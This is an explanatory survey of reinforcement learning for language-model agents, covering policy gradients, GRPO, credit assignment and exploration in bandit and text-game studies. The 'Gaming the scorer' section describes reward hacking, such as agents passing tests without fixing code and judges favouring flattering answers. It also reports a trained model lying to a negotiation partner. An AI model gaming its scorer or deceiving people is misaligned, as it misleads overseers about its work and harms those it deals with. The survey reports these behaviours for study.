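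DORA's ranking of the actions matters too. When the program drew at random from the same kind of list, Qwen scored 15% on the cooking games, less than the 29% it scored with a simple prompt. DORA also didn't help everywhere. On a set of household tasks, it scored 2.8% with each of the three smaller models, or about one success in 36 attempts. In the hardest games, no method scored above 6%.

In the cooking games, DORA used about twice as many tokens as a prompt that simply encouraged exploration. It also needs the probability of every token in an action, which most companies don't provide for their closed models.

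## Training a model on rewards from many-step interactions

The methods in the previous section leave the model's weights alone, while agentic reinforcement learning changes them.

### From one answer to many actions

In most earlier reinforcement learning on language models, the model read a prompt, wrote one response and received one score, and the episode ended. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this as a single-step decision process. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts repeatedly, and the environment responds to each action. The reward may arrive dozens of steps after the action that made it possible.

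A single answer is also a series of choices, since the model picks one token at a time, but each choice only adds that token to the existing text. By contrast, when an agent runs a command on a computer, the computer's output depends on files that the model may never have seen.

The formal setting is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process. It extends the Markov decision process described earlier by separating the true state $s_t$ from the observation $o_t$, which is the part the agent sees. Since one observation may not be enough, the agent chooses on the basis of the whole history:

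$$h_t = (u, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $u$ is the task description. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives the example of TextWorld, a text adventure game. The game's state includes every room and object, while the observation describes only what the player can see. An action is a complete command such as "open chest", and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

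### The policy gradient

A rollout $\tau$ is one complete interaction, and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The goal of training is to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, which requires estimating how $J$ changes when the weights $\theta$ change. This is difficult because the reward also depends on the environment, whose inner workings the training program usually can't access.

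Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. The probability of a rollout is a product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they disappear from the gradient, leaving

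$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The program can estimate the policy gradient by letting the model play. After each rollout, the program makes every action in that rollout more probable, in proportion to the reward.

If rewards are 0 or 1, failed rollouts have no effect under this rule. Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that failed rollouts make the actions in them less likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good one makes the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

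### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts on the same task. One training step works like this:

1. The program keeps a copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and has it attempt the same task $G$ times from the same starting point.
2. A scorer gives each rollout a reward $R_i$, for instance 1 if the game was won and 0 if not.
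3. The program compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to get the group-relative advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the actions in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable.

The last step uses a clipped objective, which comes from an older method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The objective for that token is

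$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. This allows the program to make several updates from one batch of rollouts without moving too far from the model that produced them.

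Clipping limits each step but not the total change, because the next step starts from the new model. Ten increases of 20% would take a probability from 0.10 to 0.62. The full objective therefore also has a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

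The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the trained model writes, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The sum covers only the $n_i$ tokens that the model wrote in rollout $i$. The rollout also contains the environment's responses, which the model did not choose. If the training code includes them in the sum, the model learns to imitate the output of its tools, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training.

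### Four rollouts, two successes

Suppose the task is to take a key from a case, unlock a chest and open it, and four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Rollout | What the model did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the key, went north, came back, unlocked and opened the chest | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Took the key, went north and never came back | 0 | −1 |
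| 3 | Went north without the key | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Took the key, unlocked and opened the chest | 1 | +1 |

Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. The pointless trip north in rollout 1 gets +1, just like opening the chest, and taking the key in rollout 2 gets −1 although it was the right move. These errors partly cancel out over the group. Taking the key gets +1 twice and −1 once, while going north gets +1 once and −1 twice. With enough rollouts, useful actions get a higher average advantage than irrelevant ones, but a long task has many irrelevant actions and needs many rollouts to tell the two apart.

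If only one of the four rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Training programs then set the advantages to zero or skip the group, and the model learns nothing from it.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

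$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of four rollouts has an 88% chance of including both a success and a failure when the model succeeds half the time, a 15% chance when it succeeds 4% of the time, and an 8% chance when it succeeds 98% of the time. Groups of 16 would raise the 15% to 48% but need four times as many rollouts. In agentic tasks, rollouts can be slow because the model has to wait for the environment after each action.

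### Giving credit to single steps

One way to tackle the credit assignment problem without training another network is to compare actions that different rollouts took in the same situation. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, does this. It finds states that occur more than once in a group of rollouts and calculates the discounted reward that followed each visit. It then normalises these returns in the same way as GRPO normalises whole-rollout scores:

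$$A^{\text{step}} = \frac{G_t - \text{mean of returns from the same state}}{\text{standard deviation of those returns}}$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The final advantage is the whole-rollout advantage plus this one times a fixed weight.

In the example, the model stood beside the locked chest with the key in hand four times, twice in rollout 1 and once each in rollouts 2 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step-level advantages are:

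| Visit | Next action | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1, first visit | Go north | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| Rollout 1, second visit | Unlock chest | 0.90 | +0.72 |
| Rollout 2 | Go north | 0 | −1.70 |
| Rollout 4 | Unlock chest | 0.90 | +0.72 |

Going north is now given less credit than unlocking the chest, even in the rollout that eventually succeeded. The detour still gets positive credit because the model later returned and finished the task. Without discounting, the detour and the two unlocking actions would all get +0.58. *PTGPO* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of grouping by state, because an action gets credit or blame for later decisions. It instead arranges the rollouts in a tree by the initial steps they share.

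Other methods address different weaknesses in the same approach. *AdaStep* (2026) describes whole-rollout credit as accurate but coarse, and step-level credit as finer but noisy because chance events later in the rollout affect it. It therefore adjusts the weight of step-level credit for each group of matching states. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the estimates are sensitive to small or unbalanced groups, as in the table above, where one unlucky visit determines most of the result.

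*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching states by observation can also group steps with different histories. A player who has already searched the room to the north and one who hasn't may see the same text, but going north is useful only for the second. If no two rollouts pass through the same state, there are no matching steps to compare.

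PPO assigns credit to actions using a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from each point. An action gets a positive advantage if it leads to a better position than the critic predicted. The critic typically has to be about as large as the model itself, which according to Shen and colleagues roughly doubles the memory and computation. Critics can also be unstable at the scale of language models, according to *GraphHCA* (2026). *GraphHCA* instead estimates how much each action contributed by working backwards from the outcome the rollout reached.

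Designers can also add rewards for individual turns, such as a small bonus for picking up the key. This requires them to know which intermediate steps are useful, and a badly chosen bonus can make the model worse. *What Broke & Why* reports that naive per-turn rewards lowered performance by 14 percentage points and recommends calibrating them.

### What helped in text games and programming

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested many of these choices on small open models: Qwen2.5 in 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. They organised the tests around the environment, the reward and the policy. Most of the tests used TextWorld, with 100 new games for evaluation. The model had to write its own commands without a list of valid ones.

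One set of experiments varied the number of rooms and objects in the games. PPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 17% to 88% in games with two rooms and three objects, and from 3% to 51% in games with eight rooms and twelve objects. Quadrupling only the number of objects made the games harder (54% success after training) than quadrupling only the number of rooms (68%).

Skills from easier games carried over to harder ones to some extent. A model trained on games with eight rooms and three objects won 51% of the games with eight rooms and twelve objects, the same share as a model trained directly on those games. A model trained only on two-room games won 27%. Training on a variety of tasks also helped in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With the same number of training tasks, training on a mixture of four other task types gave 82% success on simple pick-and-place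 tasks, compared with 63% for training on pick-and-place alone.

Success after training rose from 73% with a limit of eight steps per game to 80% with twelve and 88% with sixteen. The 15-point rise is about 2.7 times its standard error with 100 test games. This suggests that the extra steps help, although the researchers conclude that allowing more than eight makes little difference when the shortest solution takes four.

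One experiment compared a single reward at the end of each game with more frequent rewards for training the 7-billion-parameter model on another set of TextWorld games. Before this training, the model won 29% of the games.

| Average steps per reward | After PPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

RLOO, which has no critic, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Rewards about every three steps helped RLOO considerably but did not help PPO. PPO did benefit from very frequent rewards, so it is unclear why moderately frequent ones made no difference. An unlucky run could be responsible, since the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

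Reward design had the largest effect in SWE-Gym, where the model fixes real software. Qwen3-8B scored 4% before training. It scored 4.2% after training with a reward only for passing every test, and 22% with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. The researchers trained with groups of four attempts at the same task. If the training tasks were as hard as the evaluation tasks, at most about 15% of groups would have contained a full success at the start, so the first reward plausibly failed because it gave the model almost no signal.

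However, the "success rate" here seems to be the average share of tests passed, which the researchers say they report for SWE-Gym. The 22% figure supports this reading, because the share of tasks solved out of 25 would normally be a multiple of 4%. If so, the partial reward trained the model on the same measure that the evaluation used. The gain could still be real, but the model could have passed 22% of tests while fixing far fewer than 22% of the bugs.

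The researchers varied the policy's training method and starting point. The table shows success rates in TextWorld, where the harder games have four rooms, six objects and eight-step solutions.

| Games and model size | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.5 billion | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| Harder, 1.5 billion | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Easier, 7 billion | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
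| Harder, 7 billion | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

PPO did best throughout, so its critic seems to have been worth training at these sizes. RLOO beat GRPO in three of these four comparisons, although the paper's conclusion recommends both PPO and GRPO over RLOO. RLOO's advantages, which are +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67 for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, differ from GRPO's only in how strongly they count each group. It is therefore surprising that one method reached 51% and the other 18% on the easier games. Repeated training runs would help show whether the method or its settings caused the gap.

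Reducing the weight of the drift penalty (the KL weight) from 0.01 to 0.001 also lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score early in training from 78% to 43%, with all other settings equal. Reducing the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 lowered the 78% to 66%. The program applied this discount per token rather than per action, so a reward 100 tokens away counted for 37% of its value.

After imitating 60 perfect solutions, the small model reached 85% with only 400 practice games. Without demonstrations, it reached 88% with 5,000 games. The model trained with demonstrations also won 59% of the harder games, compared with 12% for practice alone.

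Wang and Ammanabrolu's results support using demonstrations more clearly than they support the claim that reinforcement learning is still essential for generalisation. A model that imitated 100 solutions and never practised won 95% of the easier games and 55% of the harder ones. A model that combined imitation with practice did worse on the easier games and 4 points better on the harder ones, a difference well within the error for 100 test games. The comparison assumes that a demonstration takes ten times the resources of a practice game, which makes the totals for the two approaches equal. The demonstrations also have to fit the task, because starting with solutions from ALFWorld made training on TextWorld collapse.

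### Snake, Frozen Lake and luck

In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) adapted GRPO to games by giving every step the advantage of the whole episode, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on two small grid games. To save computation, they included only the current state in the prompt at each step. They repeated each main experiment eight times, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

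In Snake, eating an apple earns 1 point, and a collision loses 3 points and ends the game. Training raised the average score from −2.61 to −1.49, but the eight trained models' scores had a standard deviation of 1.09, and the best model scored 0.45. On average, the trained models did no better than an untrained Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, which scored −1.26. A small network that learned Snake by deep Q-learning, the method used for the bandit adversary, scored 4.58.

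In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid with holes to reach a goal worth 1 point. The trained models averaged 0.57, compared with −0.16 for the small model before training and 0.38 for the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. The game never gives negative points, so the negative score must include the 0.5-point penalty that the researchers applied for each invalid action. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to give valid commands rather than finding better routes.

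Models trained on Snake improved on Frozen Lake from −0.21 to 0.05, but this too could be due largely to fewer invalid commands. Training on ordinary Frozen Lake had a negligible effect on Snake scores, but it raised scores from 0.04 to 0.23 on a slippery version of Frozen Lake, in which the player often slides sideways.

The researchers also tested the Snake models on a version of the game where eating an apple lost the player a point. The prompt explained this, but the best Snake player kept going for the apples and did considerably worse than the original model. Across all eight models, the average fell by only 0.21, less than its standard error of about 0.29. So training can teach a habit that overrides the instructions, but it doesn't always do so.

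Dilkes and colleagues suggest that the large variation between models came from too little exploration and coarse credit assignment. Sampling varies a model's wording more than its moves, which is the problem DORA was designed to solve, so finding a good strategy depends partly on luck. To use computation more efficiently, they generated 100 episodes per step and trained on 25, favouring those with extreme advantages. This scored −0.72, compared with −0.86 for training on all 100, and took less than a third of the time. The time saving is clear, but the difference in score is tiny compared with the variation between models.

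### How training goes wrong

When success is rare, most groups contain only failures, so the model hardly improves and success stays rare. Shen and colleagues call this loop the sparse-reward closure. Partial rewards, demonstrations and easier starting tasks can all break it. ARPO, a 2025 system, addresses it by storing successful rollouts and replacing one failure with a stored success when a whole group fails.

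The opposite problem is that the rollouts become too similar. Clipping contributes because it allows a token with probability 0.50 to rise to 0.60 in one step, but one with probability 0.01 to rise only to 0.012. Common actions can therefore take over quickly, while unusual ones become more likely only slowly, even when they work. In the extreme case, the model writes nearly the same text every time and every rollout in a group gets the same score. DAPO, a 2025 method, raises the upper clipping limit to let the probability of rare tokens rise faster.

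Once all the advantages are zero, only the drift penalty changes the weights. The penalty should pull the model back towards its starting point, but *What Broke & Why* reports a case in which the model's output collapsed instead.

The usual warning sign is falling entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this can miss a failure it calls template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies when it attempts the same task again, but it no longer depends on which task it is. For example, a model might write many different paragraphs about exploring carefully, any of which would fit any game. The mutual information between the task $X$ and the reasoning $Z$ can detect this:

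$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning across all tasks and $H(Z \mid X)$ is its average entropy within one task. If both are high and equal, the reasoning is varied but contains no information about the task. In *RAGEN-2*'s experiments, an estimate of the difference between them tracked performance much better than entropy did. The paper attributes the collapse to tasks whose rollouts all score about the same. These tasks provide little useful signal, while the drift penalty and similar terms keep acting on the model at full strength. Its remedy is to train only on tasks with enough variation in reward.

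The training loss is an even worse guide, because a loss near zero doesn't mean that training has finished. In the four-rollout example, the advantages add up to zero, so the main part of the objective is zero at the start of the update, even though its gradient is not. *What Broke & Why* recommends watching the spread of rewards and the share of groups in which all scores are equal.

The training objective can cause long, rambling failures. It averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in an 800-token failure gets a quarter of the penalty that each token in a 200-token failure gets. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. Shen and colleagues list a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes this averaging and the division by the standard deviation, but makes updates noisier.

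Some failures are ordinary software errors, which can make it look as if the model can't learn. *What Broke & Why* mentions a missing reward that the program silently counted as zero, and a standard prompt template for the model QwQ-32B that formatted text differently during rollouts than during training.

### Gaming the scorer

A model can also score well without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Shen and colleagues, the form this takes depends on how outputs are scored. A fixed rule can have loopholes, so a coding agent might satisfy the tests without fixing the program. A network trained to predict human preferences can give high scores to outputs unlike anything in its training data. A language model acting as judge may favour long or flattering answers.

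Gaming the scorer is different from harmful behaviour that the reward does not rule out. The small Qwen model that Piche and colleagues trained to divide coins sometimes lied to its partner. It did win the coins it was scored on, and the score was not meant to measure honesty.

*What Broke & Why* documents a related problem with rewards that combine several goals. The component that varies most has the most influence on training, even if it matters least. Suppose four rollouts all fail, and one also loses 0.5 points for a formatting error. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the group-relative advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. These are as large as the advantages in a group where three rollouts succeed and one fails, so the formatting error affects training as strongly as a task failure would, even though the group provides no training signal about the task.

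The recommended fix is to count the secondary goals only when the main task succeeds. This stops the model from earning points for attempts that meet the secondary goals but fail the main task. It also removes the only training signal in groups where every attempt fails, which could be a problem early in training, when a model may still need to learn to give valid commands.

The clearest sign of gaming is a training score that keeps rising while an independent measure doesn't. Wang and Ammanabrolu could have made this comparison in SWE-Gym, where they trained Qwen3-8B on tests written by other models and evaluated it on the real ones. It scored 7.2% with tests from CodeRM-8B and 9.3% with tests from GPT-4.1, compared with 22% when it trained on the real tests. But they report only the scores on the real tests. The model may have exploited flaws in the generated tests or just learned little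 from them, and its scores on the generated tests would help show which happened.

Shen and colleagues describe the drift penalty as the standard way to limit reward hacking, because a scorer becomes less reliable as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. But the penalty also applies to useful changes. DAPO drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from that starting behaviour.

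## Training a model to explore and to act on what it knows

Training on rewards can only reinforce actions that the model sometimes takes. A model that settles on one arm after a few trials produces little evidence about the others, so more training may not teach it to explore. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured three faults in the models, then trained the two smaller ones to see what changed.

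The paper's bandits had 5, 10 or 20 arms and lasted 50 trials. In the main tests, the arms were coloured buttons, the prompt contained the raw history, and the model could write up to 256 tokens, including its answer. Rewards varied around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. The paper says the averages lay between 0 and 1, which would limit regret to 50 over 50 trials, but it plots regret on scales that run to 70, so the averages may have been more spread out. The spread affects how hard the task is, because arms whose averages differ by less than 1 are very hard to tell apart in 50 trials with that much noise.

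### Three faults in the untrained models

In this study, greediness means favouring the best of a few arms while leaving others untried. It is measured by coverage, the share of arms the model has chosen at least once. With ten arms, the smallest model covered 40% on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three covered about 25%. The models rarely tried a new arm after the tenth trial. With twenty arms, even the largest models covered only 45%, whereas picking at random for 50 trials would cover about 92%.

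The arms' names also affected how many of them the model tried. With numbers instead of colours as names, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of the arms when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty.

Coverage, the share of arms tried at least once, detects only one way of failing to explore. Gemma 2 often failed this way, leaving some arms untried. The greedy algorithm tries every arm once, so its coverage is 100%, but it often abandons the best arm afterwards.

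Frequency bias means choosing whichever arm appears most often in the record, even if another has given a higher reward. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues recorded 2 to 10 random choices, repeated the last line of the record up to 100 times, and calculated the probability the model gave each of ten arms. They counted a choice of the most common arm as frequency bias only if another arm in the record had a higher reward. The smallest model showed this bias in 96% of its choices, compared with 14% for the largest, which mostly chose the arm with the highest reward.

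This design can separate a habit of repeating choices from a preference for reward, which an ordinary bandit run cannot do. The small model mostly copied earlier choices and the large one mostly followed the rewards, so evidence of a repetition habit in one model may not apply to a larger one from the same family.

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between working out the right action and taking it. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value, and choose accordingly, for 50 trials on each of 64 bandits, with up to 2,048 tokens per trial. They counted its reasoning as correct if the arm with the highest calculated value was the one UCB would rank highest, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time according to the main text, and 89% according to the appendix. Yet it mostly took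 the greedy action, which was the arm with the highest UCB value among those it had already tried.

### What 58% and 64% are shares of

The paper gives two different figures, 64% and 58%, for how often the model acted greedily when its reasoning was correct. The conference version, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), has the full breakdown. The totals are sums of its figures.

| Reasoning | Greedy action | UCB's action | Other | Total |
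|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The six shares add up to about 100%, so the 58% is a share of all decisions. Of the correctly reasoned decisions, 64% were greedy (58.1 / 90.3), and in 24% the model followed its own reasoning. The first row adds up to 90%, which matches neither the 87% nor the 89%.

When the greedy action was also UCB's action, the researchers counted it as UCB's. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite value, so its choice can differ from the best tried arm only while some arm remains untried. Every choice in the greedy column must therefore be one where the model passed over an arm it had never tried. The knowing-doing gap thus largely restates low coverage, although Schmied and colleagues describe the three faults as independent.

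It's also debatable whether the model knew what to do. In the worked UCB examples that the researchers wrote for another experiment, an untried arm has no value, and the rule to try it first appears in a separate sentence. A model using that format could calculate every value correctly and still fail because it missed that rule, rather than because it didn't act on what it knew.

### What training on rewards changed

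Schmied and colleagues trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models for 30,000 updates with the clipped objective and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models wrote their own chains of thought, which the training reinforced along with the choices. Each batch used 16 bandits from a pool of 512, and the tests used bandits outside that pool.

Regret fell for both models. With ten arms, the small model's coverage was lower after 10,000 updates but finished 12 percentage points above where it started, so the model tried about one more arm per run. With twenty arms, its coverage finished 13 points higher.

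The small model also copied less. When the record contained at most ten repetitions, its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. The share of greedy choices, which pick the best-paying arm, rose only from 22% to 30%, while the share of choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%. Some of these other choices may have been useful exploration, while others were just poor. With many repetitions, the model still copied often.

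According to the abstract, training also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, the paper measures that gap in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, and reports regret, coverage and copying for smaller models after training. If the gap is mostly a failure to try new arms, the higher coverage is indirect evidence that it narrowed.

With twenty arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB after 50 trials. Schmied and colleagues treat this result as an artefact of the short run, because UCB spends the first 20 trials trying every arm and has only 30 left to use what it has learned.

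Training also helped in noughts and crosses, where each move changes the board. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the average score is the share of games won minus the share lost. Against a random opponent, the small model's average rose from 0.15 to 0.75. (The paper mistakenly equates 0.15 with winning 15% of games.) Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0. These results depended on listing the legal moves in the prompt; without the list, the average against the random opponent was 0.45.

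### Why later trials have to count

Trying an unfamiliar arm usually has a cost now and a possible benefit later. Suppose the chooser knows that arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B also pays a fixed amount, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A first try of B earns 0.5 on average, or 0.1 less than A. After that, the chooser can keep whichever arm is better, which is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0.6, B)] = 0.6 \times 0.6 + \int_{0.6}^{1} b\,db = 0.68$$

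per trial. If $n$ trials remain, including this one, the expected gain from trying B is

$$-0.1 + 0.08\,(n-1)$$

The gain is negative if only one or two trials remain and positive if three or more remain. With ten trials left, it is 0.62. A training program that gives each choice credit only for its own reward will therefore teach the model to stay with A. The program has to use the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current trial to the end of the run, as Schmied and colleagues did. If it discounts later rewards, the discount factor in this example has to be above 0.56, even in an endless run.

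The benefit is also hard to detect when rewards are noisy. If each reward had a standard deviation of 1, the total over ten trials would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, five times the gain of 0.62. The evidence for preferring the better of two familiar arms is much clearer. This difference might explain why coverage fell early in training and rose only later, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

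If a model writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before each choice, a per-token discount like the one Wang and Ammanabrolu tested would reduce the next trial's reward almost to zero. *When Greedy Wins* avoids this by using one discount within an answer and another between trials.

Immediate rewards can still teach exploration if they include a bonus for it. Schmied and colleagues added 1 point whenever the model chose an arm for the first time in a run. In the example, the first try of B would then earn 1.5 on average, compared with 0.6 for A. With this bonus, the small model's coverage after training was 70% instead of 50%, and its regret moved closer to UCB's. But the bonus is the same on every trial, so it also rewards trying a new arm on the last trial, when the information is useless.

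### Forced tries, expert examples and more reasoning

A simpler approach is to have a program choose every arm once before the model takes over. Schmied and colleagues report that this helped more than the other six mechanisms they tested, which included choosing at random on 10% of trials and adding a summary of the history. With this start, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB. This supports the view that its main problem was leaving arms untried, since it chose well once it had a reward from each.

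Another approach is to teach the model a good algorithm by example. Nie and colleagues (2024), who also created the text bandits that Schmied and colleagues used, trained models on recorded UCB runs. This is supervised learning, so the model learns to copy UCB's choices instead of discovering them through its own rewards. According to *When Greedy Wins*, the resulting improvement carried over to different reward distributions within the same class of bandits.

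Schmied and colleagues trained a small model on 32,000 UCB runs, or 1.6 million choices. One version of the data included UCB's calculations in words, and the other only its choices. Both versions brought the model's regret close to UCB's, so it could learn to choose well without writing out its reasoning first. But when the model was trained on rewards without a chain of thought, it barely matched the untrained model with one. Written reasoning seems to have helped the model find good choices during reward training, which it didn't need to do when expert examples supplied them.

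More room for reasoning also helped. When the small model could write up to 512 tokens per trial instead of 256, training brought it to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Smaller limits gave poor results. The longer reasoning uses many tokens, about 25,000 for a run of 50 trials.

### Lower regret with more abandoned arms

*When Greedy Wins* compares several of these training signals on Qwen 2.5, using five arms and a summary of each arm's number of tries and average reward. The researchers trained the models on runs of 50 trials and tested them on 64 runs of 300 trials. One group imitated UCB's written calculations. Another trained on the rewards from the arms, and a third on a score for how good the chosen arm really was. The last group received 1 point when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise.

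The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on bandits like those in its training. A choice is greedy if it is the arm with the highest average reward so far. The count of suffix failures starts at trial 150.

| Chooser | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices, first 50 trials | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 16 of 64 |
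| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0 of 64 |
| Imitating UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained on the arms' rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on the arms' true quality | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 6 of 64 |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward almost to UCB's level or slightly above it. According to the paper, training also made the model more likely to abandon the best arm. The comparison with the untrained model supports this, since a split of six failures to none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but the difference from UCB, six failures to three, could easily be luck. The untrained model's perfect record isn't a sign of skill, because it took the greedy action in only half of the first 50 trials.

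The reward for matching UCB doesn't need to include credit from later trials, because UCB's choice already accounts for the value of exploring. But this reward can encourage greedy play. UCB chose greedily in 83% of the first 50 trials, so a model that always chose greedily would earn most of the points on a similar history.

The model rewarded for matching UCB usually described a modified formula in its reasoning. The teacher's bonus for an arm with $n$ tries at trial $t$ was $0.5\sqrt{\log t / n}$, but the model replaced $\log t$ with $\log(n+1)$. For an arm with one try, the teacher's bonus grows from 0.63 at trial 5 to 1.19 at trial 300. With the same constant, the model's bonus stays at 0.42, so an arm that looks bad after one try may never be tried again.

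On bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, the model found a different formula, with a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a bonus of this form in their UCB baseline, which worked well over 100 trials. So a formula that eventually abandons arms can be a sensible choice for short runs, and the training runs lasted only 50 trials.

These results seem to conflict with those of Schmied and colleagues, who found that training increased exploration, but the models behaved differently before training. Untrained Gemma 2 left most arms untried and learned to try more of them, while untrained Qwen spread its choices too widely and learned to be more selective. Both models moved towards UCB. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can try every arm once but still abandon the best one later.

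Each training signal had its own weaknesses. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve when it trained on the arms' true quality but improved with guidance from UCB. Models that imitated UCB's calculations on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when they were later given negative rewards. The model rewarded for matching UCB's choices handled this change better.

### Practice on other tasks and over several attempts

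Training a model on each new kind of task would be impractical, so it would help if exploration skills carried over from one task to another. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on other decision tasks and tested it on the bandit task from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The trained model had lower regret than the original when there were few arms, but the advantage disappeared as more arms made exploration harder.

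In tasks with many steps, the benefit of exploring can also be delayed until a later attempt. Suppose a model plays the same treasure game twice. In the first attempt, it searches several rooms, finds the key, and runs out of moves. In the second, it goes straight to the key and wins. Ordinary training scores the first attempt as a failure, so it discourages the search that made the win possible.

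*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method called LaMer that trains on a sequence of attempts, or episodes, at the same task. The model can use what happened in earlier episodes, and earlier actions get credit for later success. In simplified form, the credit for episode $n$ out of $N$ is

$$G_n = \sum_{m=n}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n} R_m$$

where $R_m$ is the reward in episode $m$ and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the discount between episodes. If this discount factor is 0, each episode counts only for itself. At 0.8, the failed search in the example gets 0.8 points of credit for the win that followed. Ordinary training may also sample several attempts at one task, but it treats them as separate.

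*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) evaluates models in a similar way. Each episode restarts the task with the same rules and rewards, and the prompt keeps the full record of earlier episodes. The score is regret across episodes, so each episode corresponds to a single trial in a bandit. The weights stay fixed during the test, so the score measures in-context learning.

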